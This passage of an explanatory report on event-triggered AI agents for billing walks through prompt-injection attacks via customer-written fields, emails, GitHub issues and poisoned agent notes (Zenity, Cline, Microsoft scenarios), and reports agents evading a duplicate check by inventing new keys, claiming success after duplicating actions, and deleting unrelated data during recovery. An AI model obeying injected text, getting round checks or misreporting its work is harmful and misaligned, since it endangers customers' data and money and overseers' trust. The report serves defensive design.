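The approval must cover every detail that matters. If Ben approves an email and the agent then improves the wording, the runtime should treat the new text as a new request. It can detect a change by comparing a hash of the approved call with a hash of the one it is about to carry out. The runtime should also seek approval again if the facts change, even if the rules would still allow the action. Suppose Ana Ruiz wrote on Sunday evening that her bank would release the money on Tuesday. Her invoice would still be open on Monday morning, so the suspension would pass every fixed rule. The runtime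 should detect that her support record has changed since Ben received the request, and send him a new request that includes her message.

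## Events that carry hostile instructions

An attacker can write instructions into a genuine event and let a trusted system deliver them to the firm's agent, without forging an event or stealing a key. This is called prompt injection, and it works when the agent wrongly obeys text in the data it reads as an instruction. A person chatting with an agent might notice it behaving oddly, but in an unattended run nobody opens the message at any stage. A stranger fills in a field, Stripe signs and sends the notice, and the agent reads the field while it holds the firm's permissions.

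### Text that outsiders can write

Anyone who can subscribe to the firm's service can write part of a failed-payment notice, and can trigger the notice by leaving an expired card on file. The table lists what the agent may read during a run and who may have written it.

| Data | Who may have written it | What the agent needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| `customer_name` | The customer, at sign-up | The greeting |
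| `customer_email` | The customer | The address of the email |
| `customer_address`, `customer_phone`, `customer_shipping` | The customer | Nothing |
| `description`, a memo on the invoice | The firm's staff or software | Rarely anything |
| `metadata`, extra data that the firm attaches | The firm's software, which may copy in a customer's note | Depends on the firm |
| Amount, currency, dates, attempt count | Stripe or the firm's software, as numbers and fixed codes | Most decisions |
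| Messages to the support desk | The customer | Facts such as "new card arrives on Thursday" |

The support messages are the most useful to an attacker because they can be long and the agent has a good reason to read them. The agent fetches them during the run, so a filter that inspected only incoming webhooks would miss them.

The harm depends on the agent's permissions. Suppose a customer filled in the name field with an instruction to send her the details of the last 50 subscribers. An agent with Ben Carter's logins and an unrestricted email tool could do that. If its tools accepted only the customer and invoice in the verified event, the agent could not fetch the other subscribers' records, and she might get no more than an email promising her free months.

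### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one sequence of text. The runtime marks parts of the sequence with roles, such as a system role for the developer's standing instructions and a user role for the user's requests. Developers train models to treat the roles differently, but a model can still follow an instruction from the wrong part.

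Some products combine the event's data with the author's instructions before the model sees them. In Copilot Studio, both can be in one message. When a database row is added or changed, Microsoft's default message contains the row's content and an instruction to use it. If a stranger filled in the row, the agent receives the stranger's text alongside the author's, in a message it is supposed to act on.

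The sample code in Cloudflare's *Autonomous responses* has a similar weakness. It inserts the whole webhook payload into the conversation in the user role, after a short label marking it as a webhook event. Another sample does the same with the subject and body of an incoming email. A stranger's text therefore appears in the same role as the user's own requests. Developers can change this, but many copy sample code unchanged.

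Hostile text can also cause harm through a model's output. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examined automated jobs on GitHub, including a template from GitHub's official collection that summarises new issues (bug reports and requests). The template puts the issue's text in a model's prompt, then inserts the model's answer into a command that posts a comment. An attacker who influenced the answer could make the machine run other commands, even though the model itself had no tools. A firm should therefore treat a model's output as untrusted whenever the model has read a stranger's text.

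### Microsoft's finance agent

The finance agent that Defender stopped belongs to a scenario that Microsoft's security researchers published in January 2026. The attack is not a real incident, though they based it on techniques they had observed or saw emerging. The invented finance agent handles every message that arrives at a company's invoice address. It can create or update a customer record, send a confirmation to the sender, and search a file of finance policies. Its instructions restrict it to invoices and simple finance questions. The attack proceeds like this:

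1. An outsider sends an email that looks like an invoice but also contains hidden instructions.
2. The email starts a run, because the trigger accepts mail from any sender.
3. The agent reads the email and adds a step to its plan: a search for sensitive information unrelated to the invoice.
4. It adds another step, an email that sends the results to the attacker.
5. Defender blocks the search before it runs and alerts the security team.

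A fixed rule about recipients would not have helped, because the agent's job includes replying to whoever wrote, and here that person is the attacker. Blocking searches in runs started by outsiders would have stopped the theft, but it would also have kept the agent from answering a supplier's question about payment terms. The company could avoid this tradeoff by keeping in the file only documents it would be willing to show any supplier.

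In a second scenario, an employee plants instructions in a shared document. The agent opens a confidential file that the employee isn't allowed to see and tries to email its contents to an outside address. Defender blocks the email, which keeps the data inside the company, but it doesn't stop the agent from reading the file, so the data is now in the run's records. Microsoft's product works in both scenarios, but neither is evidence of how often it would work.

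### Attacks that researchers demonstrated

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a real attack on the researchers' simplified replica of a customer-service agent. The consulting firm McKinsey had built the original in Copilot Studio, and Microsoft had used it in a video to show what the product could do. The attack didn't affect McKinsey's customers. Any email to the replica's inbox started a run.

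Earlier emails had led the agent to reveal the names of its files and tools. The researchers then asked for the contents of one file, and seconds later the agent emailed them all of it, about ten rows. They obtained dozens of customer records from a connected Salesforce database with another email, as many as fit in one message. Copilot Studio's event triggers used the agent author's credentials, so the agent could fetch records that the email's sender could not.

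Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid a reward of $8,000. The original attack emails stopped working. Zenity concluded from its own tests that the fix was mainly a filter for injected instructions, and warned that attackers could get past such a filter by rewording the instructions. It advised authors to list the exact addresses that may start an agent.

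Nine months after that fix, Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) recorded another flaw in Copilot Studio, which could let an outsider without a login see sensitive information. According to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026), a stranger could fill in a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, and make the agent send customer data to an address they chose. Salesforce's Agentforce had the same weakness in a public sales enquiry form. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) credits the security company Capsule with both findings, and both vendors have released patches. These are the published cases closest to a hostile `customer_name`, because the attacker only has to fill in an ordinary form.

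SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that text in GitHub comments could hijack Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. The security engineer Aonan Guan demonstrated the attack in April 2026 with help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University. Since one method worked on three companies' products, the cause is more likely to be their common design than a programming mistake at any one of them.

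### The attack on Cline

The case of Cline, an open-source programming agent, had real victims. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a second agent, based on Claude, to sort issues opened on Cline's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger this second agent by opening an issue, and the runtime inserted the issue's title directly into the agent's prompt. The agent could also run commands on its host machine.

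The agent's permissions on GitHub looked modest. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem* that it could read the repository and write to issues but couldn't change Cline's code. However, it shared a cache of reusable files with the job that published a new test version of Cline every night. Someone who controlled the agent could plant files in the cache and, when the nightly job loaded them, steal Cline's publishing credentials. A list of the agent's permissions would not have revealed this danger, because nobody had deliberately connected the two jobs.

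The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. He writes in *Clinejection* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.5 followed the planted instructions every time he tested it on his own copy of the repository. Cline did not act on his report or reply usefully to several further messages, so he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its publishing credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry that distributes its command-line program, and left the exposed one active.

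On 17 February someone used that token to publish a version of the program that also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. It was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes a blog's figure of about 4,000 downloads, which may not equal the number of people affected. OpenClaw was the only addition, and Rizwan reports that no user data was stolen, but someone could have used the same token to publish malware.

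The thief probably got the token through the issue-sorting agent, but nobody has proved it. Khan, who found suspicious failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, considers the agent the most obvious way in but says the first step is unclear. The blog that LWN quotes presents this route as established.

Cline kept the agent switched off and stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials. It also replaced long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties every release to a specific job and version of the code. Any future agent of this kind will have read-only access and no way to run commands. These changes limit what an attacker gains when a model fails to recognise hostile text, but they do not make the model better at recognising it.

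### How often outsiders try

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI systems and found 47 attacks. Four were in projects' introductory files, and the other 43 were in issues, pull requests and comments, about one in every 3.3 million such items. The most common aim was to steal credentials that the agent could reach. One attacker tried to make visiting agents buy digital tokens.

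At that rate, the subscription firm, with 4,800 failed payments a year, would expect one attack in almost 700 years. But the rate is a poor guide for any single firm, because attackers choose their targets. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, which had adopted such agents early and in public. The search also covered only hidden text on GitHub, so it provides little evidence about attacks in plain view or in private inboxes and support desks.

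In one small project in the study, a game bot on the chat service Discord collects players' feature requests and files them as GitHub issues, which the owner's programming agent then carries out. The agent receives every request from the same trusted bot, even though any player may have written it. The firm's situation is similar because all its failed-payment notices come from Stripe.

### How one event can affect later runs

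The malicious notes that Cursor warns about can also harm people other than the customer who caused them. Suppose the failed-payment agent kept notes that all its later runs could read:

1. On Monday, a customer writes to the support desk that the billing team now wants a copy of every reminder at a new address.
2. The agent reads her message while handling her failed payment and saves the claim as a note.
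3. The run ends normally. The note had no external effect, so the pre-action checks found nothing to block.
4. On Tuesday, Ana Ruiz's payment fails. Her invoice and messages contain nothing hostile, but the agent reads the note and proposes to copy her reminder to the new address.

The firm's narrow email tool would prevent this, because it takes the address from the customer's record. With a less restricted tool, the attacker could collect the names and debts of hundreds of customers from one message. An employee who investigated Ana Ruiz's run would find a harmless event and a note written by the agent, but nothing to show who had supplied the claim.

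Private notes belong near the bottom of the scale of actions only if outsiders can't influence them. The runtime can reduce the danger by storing each note under the customer it concerns and loading it only in runs about that customer. It should also record which event led to each note, so that if the firm finds a hostile event, it can delete the resulting notes and check every run that read them. Deletion also needs care, because an agent that can delete notes might follow an instruction to delete a useful warning. The failed-payment agent might need to remember only the date each customer's new card should arrive, if there is one.

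### Warnings, filters and better models

The easiest defence is to tell the agent, in its instructions, to ignore commands in the payload. This may stop a clumsy attempt, but small changes in wording can greatly change how models treat hostile messages. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested the effect of wording with phishing emails, which try to deceive people and contain no hidden commands for a model. Eleven models acted as email agents and decided whether to follow links in 2,000 artificial emails, half of them phishing. GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of the phishing emails under a security-minded prompt and 97% under one that stressed efficiency.

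The most successful prompts told models to check whether the link's domain matched the sender's. The best one caught 93.7% of phishing emails and wrongly blocked 3.8% of legitimate ones. When attackers registered a domain and used it for both the sender and the link, these prompts' detection rates fell by up to half. In nearly all the mistakes that Litvak analysed, the model had applied the rule correctly and classified the email as genuine because the domains matched. The firm would have the same problem if it told its agent to trust messages from a customer's registered address, because an attacker can be a customer.

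Filters and special training also look better in ordinary tests than against a determined attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting their methods to each one. They broke most of the defences with success rates above 90%, although the original tests of most had found rates near zero. The 0.7% of artificial injections that OpenAI's reviewer for Codex missed is therefore weak evidence of how many it would miss if attackers studied it.

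Models resist many attacks, but a setting outside the model sometimes protects more reliably. *GitInject* (2026) tested agents that review code on GitHub. Instructions in a pull request made a reviewer based on Codex reveal a GitHub credential, while the same text failed against one based on Claude. An assistant based on Gemini wasn't exposed to this attack, however the model responded, because its setup never saved the credential to disk. A different attack on another credential failed all five times against each of three Gemini models. Five failures are weak evidence of resistance, because an attack that works one time in ten would fail five times in a row more often than not.

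Another such setting restricts who can start the agent. For one vulnerable agent, *GitInject* recommends accepting triggers only from a project's members and owners, much as Zenity recommends a list of addresses. This suits an agent that works for colleagues, but the subscription firm can't use it because any customer's payment can fail and the agent has to respond to every failure.

### Keeping a stranger's text from the acting model

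The firm can instead keep the outsiders' text away from the model that chooses actions. Ordinary code would copy only typed fields from the event, whose values must be a number, a date or an item from a fixed list. For Ana Ruiz, the model would receive the amount due, the currency, the attempt count, the decline code and the date of the next attempt. It would write an email with a placeholder for her name, and the runtime would fill in the name afterwards. If a customer had entered a command as her name, it would appear in the greeting of an email to herself, where it could do little.

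The type must restrict what the field can contain. A `name` field that accepts any text offers no protection, and neither does a `reason` field that a model fills with a free-text summary, since the summary may repeat the attacker's instruction. The firm must also apply the restriction to everything the agent fetches later in the run, including tool results and error messages.

Giving the acting model only typed fields would remove the best reason for using an agent. The model wouldn't see Ana Ruiz's message that her card arrives on Thursday, and would have no more information than a table of decline codes contains. A second model can restore some of this information. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed having one model read untrusted text without access to tools and another use the tools without ever seeing that text.

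In the firm's version, the reading model would use a customer's support messages to answer two questions. It would choose why she hasn't paid from a list of six reasons, and when she expects to pay from the next 14 days or "no date". The runtime would reject any other answer. A hostile message could still make the model choose wrongly, but only 90 pairs of answers are possible, and the firm can decide in advance what the agent may do for each. The worst result might be a reminder sent two weeks late.

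This design loses information that doesn't fit the list. If Ana Ruiz wrote that her husband had died and she needed help closing his account, the reader would have to pick "other" and the runtime would pass the case to an employee. Before using the design, the firm could run it on a few hundred old cases and count how many went to "other". If many did, the firm would save little work, and adding free text to reduce the number would bring back the risk from hostile instructions.

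### Tracking where data came from

Tracking the origin of data allows more flexibility than a short list of answers. Each value has a label that records who supplied it, and the runtime checks the labels before every action. The idea predates language-model agents. Surbatovich and colleagues (2017), in *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite*, labelled the triggers and actions of 19,323 automation rules on IFTTT. They judged about half potentially unsafe because the rules could leak private information, let outsiders influence something trusted, or both. Researchers could examine those fixed rules in advance, but an agent's runtime has to follow the data as it moves.

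Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, built a system called CaMeL that does this. It combines labels with two models:

1. The first model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the data.
3. When a step requires someone to interpret untrusted text, the second model reads the text and returns a value. It has no tools.
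4. The software labels each value with its origin and with who may see it, and passes the labels on to anything computed from it.
5. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with fixed rules and refuses or asks the user if they don't allow the call.

CaMeL suits event-driven agents because the trusted request exists before the event. The program would come from Ben's instructions for failed payments, and Ana Ruiz's messages could supply values to it but couldn't add steps. If a customer wrote an email address, a rule could forbid sending emails about anyone else to it. The runtime could still let a customer's own words appear in a reply to her, which the list of six reasons would not allow.

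The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark of tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. In the June 2025 version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. Tasks are hardest for CaMeL when the right next step depends on what a message says, because the first model has to write the program without seeing the message. A firm with many unusual cases would probably see a larger drop in completed tasks than the benchmark found, and a firm with routine payment failures a smaller one.

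An attacker who rewords her message gains much less here than against a filter, because the protection doesn't depend on recognising hostile text. The guarantee covers only what the rules forbid, so if the firm forgets a rule, the labels won't block the action it would have forbidden. The guarantee also doesn't cover false statements. A customer who doesn't intend to pay can write that her new card arrives on Thursday, and the second model will correctly report that she said so. The firm needs a limit that doesn't depend on her honesty, such as one postponement per invoice, of at most two weeks.

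## Repeated, outdated and runaway actions

An agent can also harm customers without any attack or deception. A badly timed server crash may cause it to email Ana Ruiz twice. If she pays while the agent is writing to her, it may ask for money she no longer owes. The table lists the main faults of this kind.

| Fault | Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated action | The runtime loses track of something it has already done | Two emails about one invoice | An idempotency key on the outgoing request |
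| Colliding retries | Stripe and the agent both retry the card | More attempts than either schedule allows | One system in charge of retries |
| Outdated facts | The customer pays during the run | A reminder sent after the payment | A fresh check just before the action |
| Partial completion | One of several actions fails | A suspended customer who got no email | A safe order of steps, and a stored plan for finishing or reversing them |
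| Loop | The agent's own change starts another run | Many runs for one invoice | Ignoring events that the agent caused |
| Flood | An outage produces false failure notices | A month's failures in one hour | A cap that stops the agent and alerts someone |
| Silent failure | The status describes the software, not the task | Successful runs but missing emails | A daily comparison with outside records |

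### A crash between acting and recording

Suppose the agent retries Ana Ruiz's $49 charge on Friday evening. Stripe charges the card, but the firm's server crashes before the runtime can store the result. After the restart, the runtime finds an unfinished run and starts it again, which may charge the card twice. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), nothing can completely eliminate the interval between the charge and its record, because the runtime's last record shows only that the step had started. If the runtime instead recorded the charge before sending the request, a crash between the two would leave a record of a charge that never happened.

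The runtime can often find out what happened by fetching the invoice, which will be `paid` if the charge went through. But if Stripe is still processing the first request, the invoice will still be open. Emails are harder to check because the invoice doesn't record them.

An idempotency key helps in both cases if the receiving service supports it. The runtime attaches the key to its request, as a sender can with Cursor's automations. According to *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), Stripe returns the original charge if a request repeats a key with the same details, and rejects the request if the details differ.

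### What to build the key from

A repeated request must carry the same key as the original, while a new action needs a new one. Whether this works depends on what the runtime builds the key from.

| Key built from | Two notices report one failure | The run restarts after a crash | The firm wants a second retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random number for each request | Two attempts | Two attempts | Goes ahead |
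| The event ID | Two attempts | One attempt | Blocked unless a new event starts it |
| All details of the request | One attempt if the details match | Two attempts if the model changes a detail | Blocked |
| The invoice, action and attempt number | One attempt | One attempt | Goes ahead |

Cloudflare's sample code uses the event's ID as the key when it passes a webhook to an agent. This keeps a redelivered webhook from starting the same work twice, but the ID is a poor key for the charge itself because one failed payment can produce several events with different IDs. Stripe occasionally sends duplicate events with different IDs, and a firm subscribed to both `invoice.payment_failed` and `payment_intent.payment_failed` would receive two notices of every decline. Each notice would produce a different key, so the agent would attempt the charge twice.

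A key such as `in_001:retry:1` avoids this, because both notices lead to the same invoice. The final number should come from the runtime's own count of the agent's retries, not from Stripe's `attempt_count`. If an automatic retry raised Stripe's count between the crash and the restart, the runtime would build a different key and Stripe would treat the repeated request as new. The firm allows the agent only one retry per invoice, so the final number is always 1.

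After a restart, a language model may word an email differently or choose a different amount. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) identifies repeated requests by a key computed from the agent, the type of action, its contents and a period of time. This works when the runtime resends an identical request moments later. But if the runtime computed the key again after a restart, one changed word in the email would produce a new key. The key could also change if the restart fell in the next time period.

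The firm should therefore store the complete request and its key before sending it. After a crash, the runtime can resend the stored request without running the model again. If a bug causes the model to run again anyway, and it changes the amount from $49 to $45 under the same key, Stripe rejects the request, which alerts the firm to the bug.

The model shouldn't choose the key. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) had a small open model choose keys for its own actions in 17 test cases. In three instances, their software detected that the model was repeating finished work and reported a conflict, and each time the model got around it by inventing a new key. This was a small pilot with one model and one prompt. *Mnemosyne* (2026) proposes a stricter design that records what each payment is for and rejects a second payment for the same debt, even if the agent has changed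 the key. For the subscription firm, the debt would be Ana Ruiz's November invoice.

Keys also fail to prevent duplicates across services, because each service recognises only the keys it has received. If the firm's email service stops answering and the runtime switches to a backup, the backup will send the reminder even if the original service already has. In tests reported in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026), a runtime that had lost its record of the first supplier and switched to another duplicated the action in every run, whether or not the suppliers checked for duplicates. When the runtime kept the record and returned to the original supplier, that supplier's duplicate checks prevented a second action.

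For services that don't accept keys, *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) recommends recording each attempt before sending it and, after a crash, holding every unresolved attempt until a person decides what to do with it. If the server crashed with 20 emails in progress, Ben Carter would have to check whether each one had been sent, because resending them all could give up to 20 customers a second email.

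### How often agents repeat an action

Li simulated six services, including billing and email, and made requests fail in controlled ways over 25,930 runs. The table shows how often the six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, carried out an action more than once.

| Fault | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The action worked, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| The action worked, but the service reported an error | 8% |
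| The request took effect after the agent had stopped waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered one request twice | 74% |

The models handled lost replies well because they checked what had happened before trying again. Checking doesn't help when a request is slow to take effect, because the agent finds nothing and sends the request again, and both take effect. In Li's main experiment, slow requests took effect after 90 seconds, and all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending produced duplicates. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, agents that had to wait an hour before checking still produced duplicates in 16% of runs.

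Idempotency keys worked much better. When every service accepted them, agents used them in 98% of runs and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first request or changed it for the second. A runtime that creates the keys itself would avoid both mistakes.

Many network libraries automatically resend a failed request without reporting the retry to the program that made the request. When Li simulated this behaviour, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The firm should switch off these retries for any charge or email that has no key.

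Each task ended with a request to do everything exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could have resolved. The firm should include such a sentence, though it did little to prevent duplicates when the network delivered a request twice.

Li caused all these faults deliberately, so the results don't show how often they occur in practice. But the firm sends hundreds of emails a month, so it should expect to lose a reply occasionally.

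### Two systems retrying one card

An idempotency key doesn't prevent Stripe and the agent from both retrying Ana Ruiz's card, because Stripe's automatic retries don't carry the firm's key and the two attempts are separate charges rather than accidental repeats of one request. If the agent retried at 08:59 on 4 November and Stripe retried on schedule at 09:00, her bank could decline the card twice within a minute because her account was empty.

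The original charge, Stripe's eight automatic retries and the agent's single retry make ten attempts in two weeks. If the firm instead let the agent retry once after each of Stripe's nine failed attempts, the total would be 18.

Visa and Mastercard limit how often a business may retry a declined card, and exceeding the limits can lead to fees. The limits change, so the firm should get the current ones from its payment provider and count every attempt, including those Stripe makes. Frequent declines may also make a bank more suspicious of the firm's later charges.

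The firm should put one system in charge of retries, and leaving them all to Stripe avoids the collision. If the firm wants to keep the agent's retry tool, the runtime could allow a retry only after Stripe has finished its own schedule. An empty `next_payment_attempt` field is a sign that the schedule has finished, but firms that use Stripe's automations feature have to check the separate `invoice.updated` notice.

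### Facts that change during a run

A fact can be true when the agent checks it and false when the agent acts on it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | The runtime fetches Ana Ruiz's invoice, which is open |
| 09:00:10 | The agent reads her support messages and starts writing |
| 09:00:40 | She pays on the invoice page |
| 09:01:30 | The runtime sends her a reminder to pay |

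If the runtime fetched the invoice again just before sending the email, it would catch this payment. The gap between the check and the email would shrink from 90 seconds to perhaps half a second, but she could still pay in that time. Some services let the runtime close the gap with a conditional request, which they carry out only if the record is still in the expected state. An email can't be made conditional on the invoice in this way, so the reminder should tell her to ignore it if she has just paid.

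Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for this problem in 66 tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark that the CaMeL researchers also used. In 56 of the tasks, an agent had to read something and later act as if it hadn't changed. This shows how often the problem could arise, but not how often a change would cause harm.

They tested three defences with GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage outdated checks reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53.
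- Software that looked for risky pairs of tool calls found 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% in the agent's plans.
- Combining the check and the action in one tool cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three defences, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The combined tool is the most useful of the three for the firm because it works regardless of how the model plans. For example, an email tool could fetch the invoice itself and block the email if the status was `paid`.

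*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found only two papers on this problem in agents. One was Lilienthal and Hong's, and the other showed that web pages could change between an agent's plan and its action in ten open-source browser agents.

Two runs can also interfere with each other. Suppose the firm has set up a second trigger for support messages, and Ana Ruiz writes to the support desk while the agent is handling her failed payment. Both runs might find that nobody has emailed her about the invoice, and each might then send an email. The runtime should allow only one run per customer at a time. Cloudflare similarly advises that code for its own agents wait for any response in progress to finish before acting on a webhook, because it may otherwise read outdated messages.

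Some runs have to last for days, such as one that waits for payday before retrying a card. Allam explains that a Trigger.dev run can pause until a matching webhook arrives. The firm's run could wait for either `invoice.paid` or the end of the third day, and stop if `invoice.paid` arrived first. It would still have to fetch the invoice before charging the card, because the payment notice might be late.

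### When only half the work succeeds

When one action succeeds and the next fails, a customer can be left worse off than if the agent had done nothing. Suppose Ben approves a suspension and the runtime blocks Ana Ruiz's access, but the email service rejects the message that explains why. Ana would be locked out with no explanation. According to Microsoft, a failed action in Copilot Studio can end the session, in which case the remaining steps would not run either.

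The runtime could respond with a compensating action, which reverses the effect of an earlier one. Here it would restore her access until it could send the email. But compensation doesn't erase what happened. She might have tried to log in before her access was restored, and no later action can remove an email from her inbox. Under Li's test, a double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged twice.

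A better order of steps often makes compensation unnecessary:

1. The runtime emails Ana Ruiz that her access will end the next day.
2. If the email service doesn't accept the message, the runtime stops and tells Ben.
3. The next day, the runtime fetches her invoice and subscription again.
4. If she still owes the money, the runtime suspends her access and checks that the suspension worked.

If the process fails after the first step, she has received a warning and keeps her access for longer than the firm intended. The firm loses at most a few dollars, while the original order could have left her without the service for an evening.

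The runtime should also check that the service made every requested change. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues warn that a service may return a success code after making only some of them. For example, a suspension might block the website but leave the mobile app working. In their design, each check returns "true", "false" or "unknown", and the runtime repeats an action only after a "false".

Agents that improvise after a failure often make things worse. Trofimov and Novikov studied recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps that agents operate by writing short programs. If a program failed halfway, the agent usually rewrote it and ran it again, although some of its actions had already taken effect. They examined a sample of 143 cases with a confirmed partial result and a clear outcome:

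| What the agent did after the failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeated an effect, such as a purchase | 20 |
| Deleted something unrelated to the task, such as the earlier contents of a shopping cart | 4 |
| Made a new change that nobody wanted, such as ordering the wrong product | 6 |
| No harm | 113 |

After adjusting for their sampling method, they estimated that about 25% of such recoveries caused harm, with a plausible range of 16% to 34%. In all 30 harmful cases, the damage remained at the end of the run. These agents weren't good at fixing their own mistakes, so the firm should write its compensating actions in ordinary code and send anything unexpected to an employee.

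The estimate may not apply to newer agents. Most of the cases came from older models such as GPT-4o or from one open model, and nearly all involved shopping. An idempotency key built from the details of each action would have caught every harmful action in only 14 to 18 of the 30 cases, depending on which details it included. It would also have matched necessary actions in 30 cases. For instance, an agent may need to add the same product again after clearing a cart.

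### When the agent starts itself

If an agent's action causes an event that matches its own trigger, the agent starts again. If the failed-payment agent uses its retry tool on Ana Ruiz's card and the bank declines it again, Stripe reports the new failure. The firm's trigger accepts only notices with an `attempt_count` of 1, but the agent's own retries don't raise that count, so the new notice starts another run.

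If each cycle took a minute, her bank could receive 60 attempts in an hour. The firm's runtime protects against this by discarding further notices about the same invoice and allowing only one retry per invoice. A firm that removed the duplicate filter to react to every failed retry would have only the retry limit to prevent repeated attempts.

A harmless change can also start a loop. Suppose the firm used Copilot Studio's trigger for changed database rows on its customer table, and the agent wrote "waiting for new card" in Ana Ruiz's row. That change could start another run, which might write the same note again. If each run took two minutes, there would be 720 runs a day for one customer.

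Microsoft warns that an agent can exceed its quota if its triggers fire too often, and the service may then slow the agent down. The slowdown limits the damage from a loop, but it also delays the agent's intended work.

The firm can prevent most loops by ignoring events that its own agent caused. Stripe's events include the ID of the request that caused them, so the runtime can compare it with the IDs of the agent's own requests. In the customer table, the runtime can ignore changes made by the agent's service account. If the agent used Ben's login, the runtime couldn't tell his changes from the agent's. The runtime should also skip writes that wouldn't change a value, and stop after, say, three runs for one invoice in a day.

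Repetition can also happen within a single run, where filtering triggers doesn't help. In one AppWorld task, an agent kept creating copies of the same address under new names, making 13 unwanted changes in total. Only a limit on actions within the run would have stopped it.

### Floods and caps

Even a reliable agent makes mistakes in ordinary operation. With an error rate of 1%, the firm would see about four wrong actions a month. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in a given month is about 98%.

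An outage can do much more damage in an hour. If a fault at the payment provider makes 3,000 successful charges look like failures, the notices will still have valid signatures, and fetching the invoices won't help because the provider's own records are wrong. Even an agent that handled every notice perfectly would send 3,000 reminders to people who had paid.

| Situation | Events | Wrong actions without a cap | Wrong actions with a cap of 50 an hour |
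|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary month, with a 1% error rate | 400 | About 4 | About 4 |
| One hour of false notices | 3,000 | 3,000 | 50 |
| The same notices by 48 hours later, if the runtime keeps working through the queue | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,400 |

When the agent reaches the cap, the runtime should stop all emails, keep the events in the queue and alert an employee. If the outage in the last row happened on a Saturday morning and nobody looked until Monday, a runtime that only slowed the agent to 50 emails an hour would still have contacted most of the 3,000 customers.

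A cap that stops the agent will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. On the first of the month, the firm could have more than 50 real payment failures within minutes. It could raise the cap for that day, but the share of charges that fail is a better test. About 4% fail on a normal renewal day. If 100 of the last 200 failed, something is probably wrong with the payment system, however busy the day is.

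The runtime has to keep this count across all runs, because each run handles only one customer and can't detect that 2,999 others have started. Suspensions need a much lower cap than emails. The firm expects about 40 suspension requests a month, so a limit of ten an hour would rarely interfere with Ben's work.

### Success reports that hide failures

A firm can't rely on an agent or its runtime to report these faults. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code routine can show a green status even if the network settings blocked a request or a connector's tools were missing, because the status covers only infrastructure errors.

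An agent's report of success doesn't rule out duplicate actions. In Li's test, agents that had duplicated an action reported the task as completed 90% of the time, and in 80% of cases they also listed nothing as uncertain. In *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, all 60 restarted runs eventually returned success, although 25 had carried out an action twice. The researchers chose those conditions to produce failures, so the numbers don't measure how reliable such systems are.

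The firm should check outside records instead. Once a day, ordinary code could compare Stripe's invoices with the email service's list of sent messages and the firm's list of suspended customers:

| Comparison | Fault it reveals |
|---|---|
| A failed invoice with no email | A dropped event or a silent failure |
| Two first reminders for one invoice | A repeated action |
| A reminder sent after the customer paid | An outdated fact |
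| A suspended customer with no open invoice | An outdated approval or an unfinished reversal |

The code has to compare individual invoices, because totals can be misleading. If three customers received no email and three others received two, the firm would still count 400 emails for 400 invoices.

This comparison finds more harmful recoveries than a monitor that looks only for repeated calls. In Trofimov and Novikov's sample, such a monitor found 75% of the duplicated effects but only 41% of all harmful recoveries, because a wrong order or a deletion may happen only once.

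### Agents in changing test environments

Most tests of agents use a world that changes only when the agent acts. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, built for Meta, in which the world also changes on its own. It simulates a smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a shopping app. The clock runs while the model is processing, and new events can arrive during a task. In one task, the agent has to update an appointment if a friend suggests a different time.

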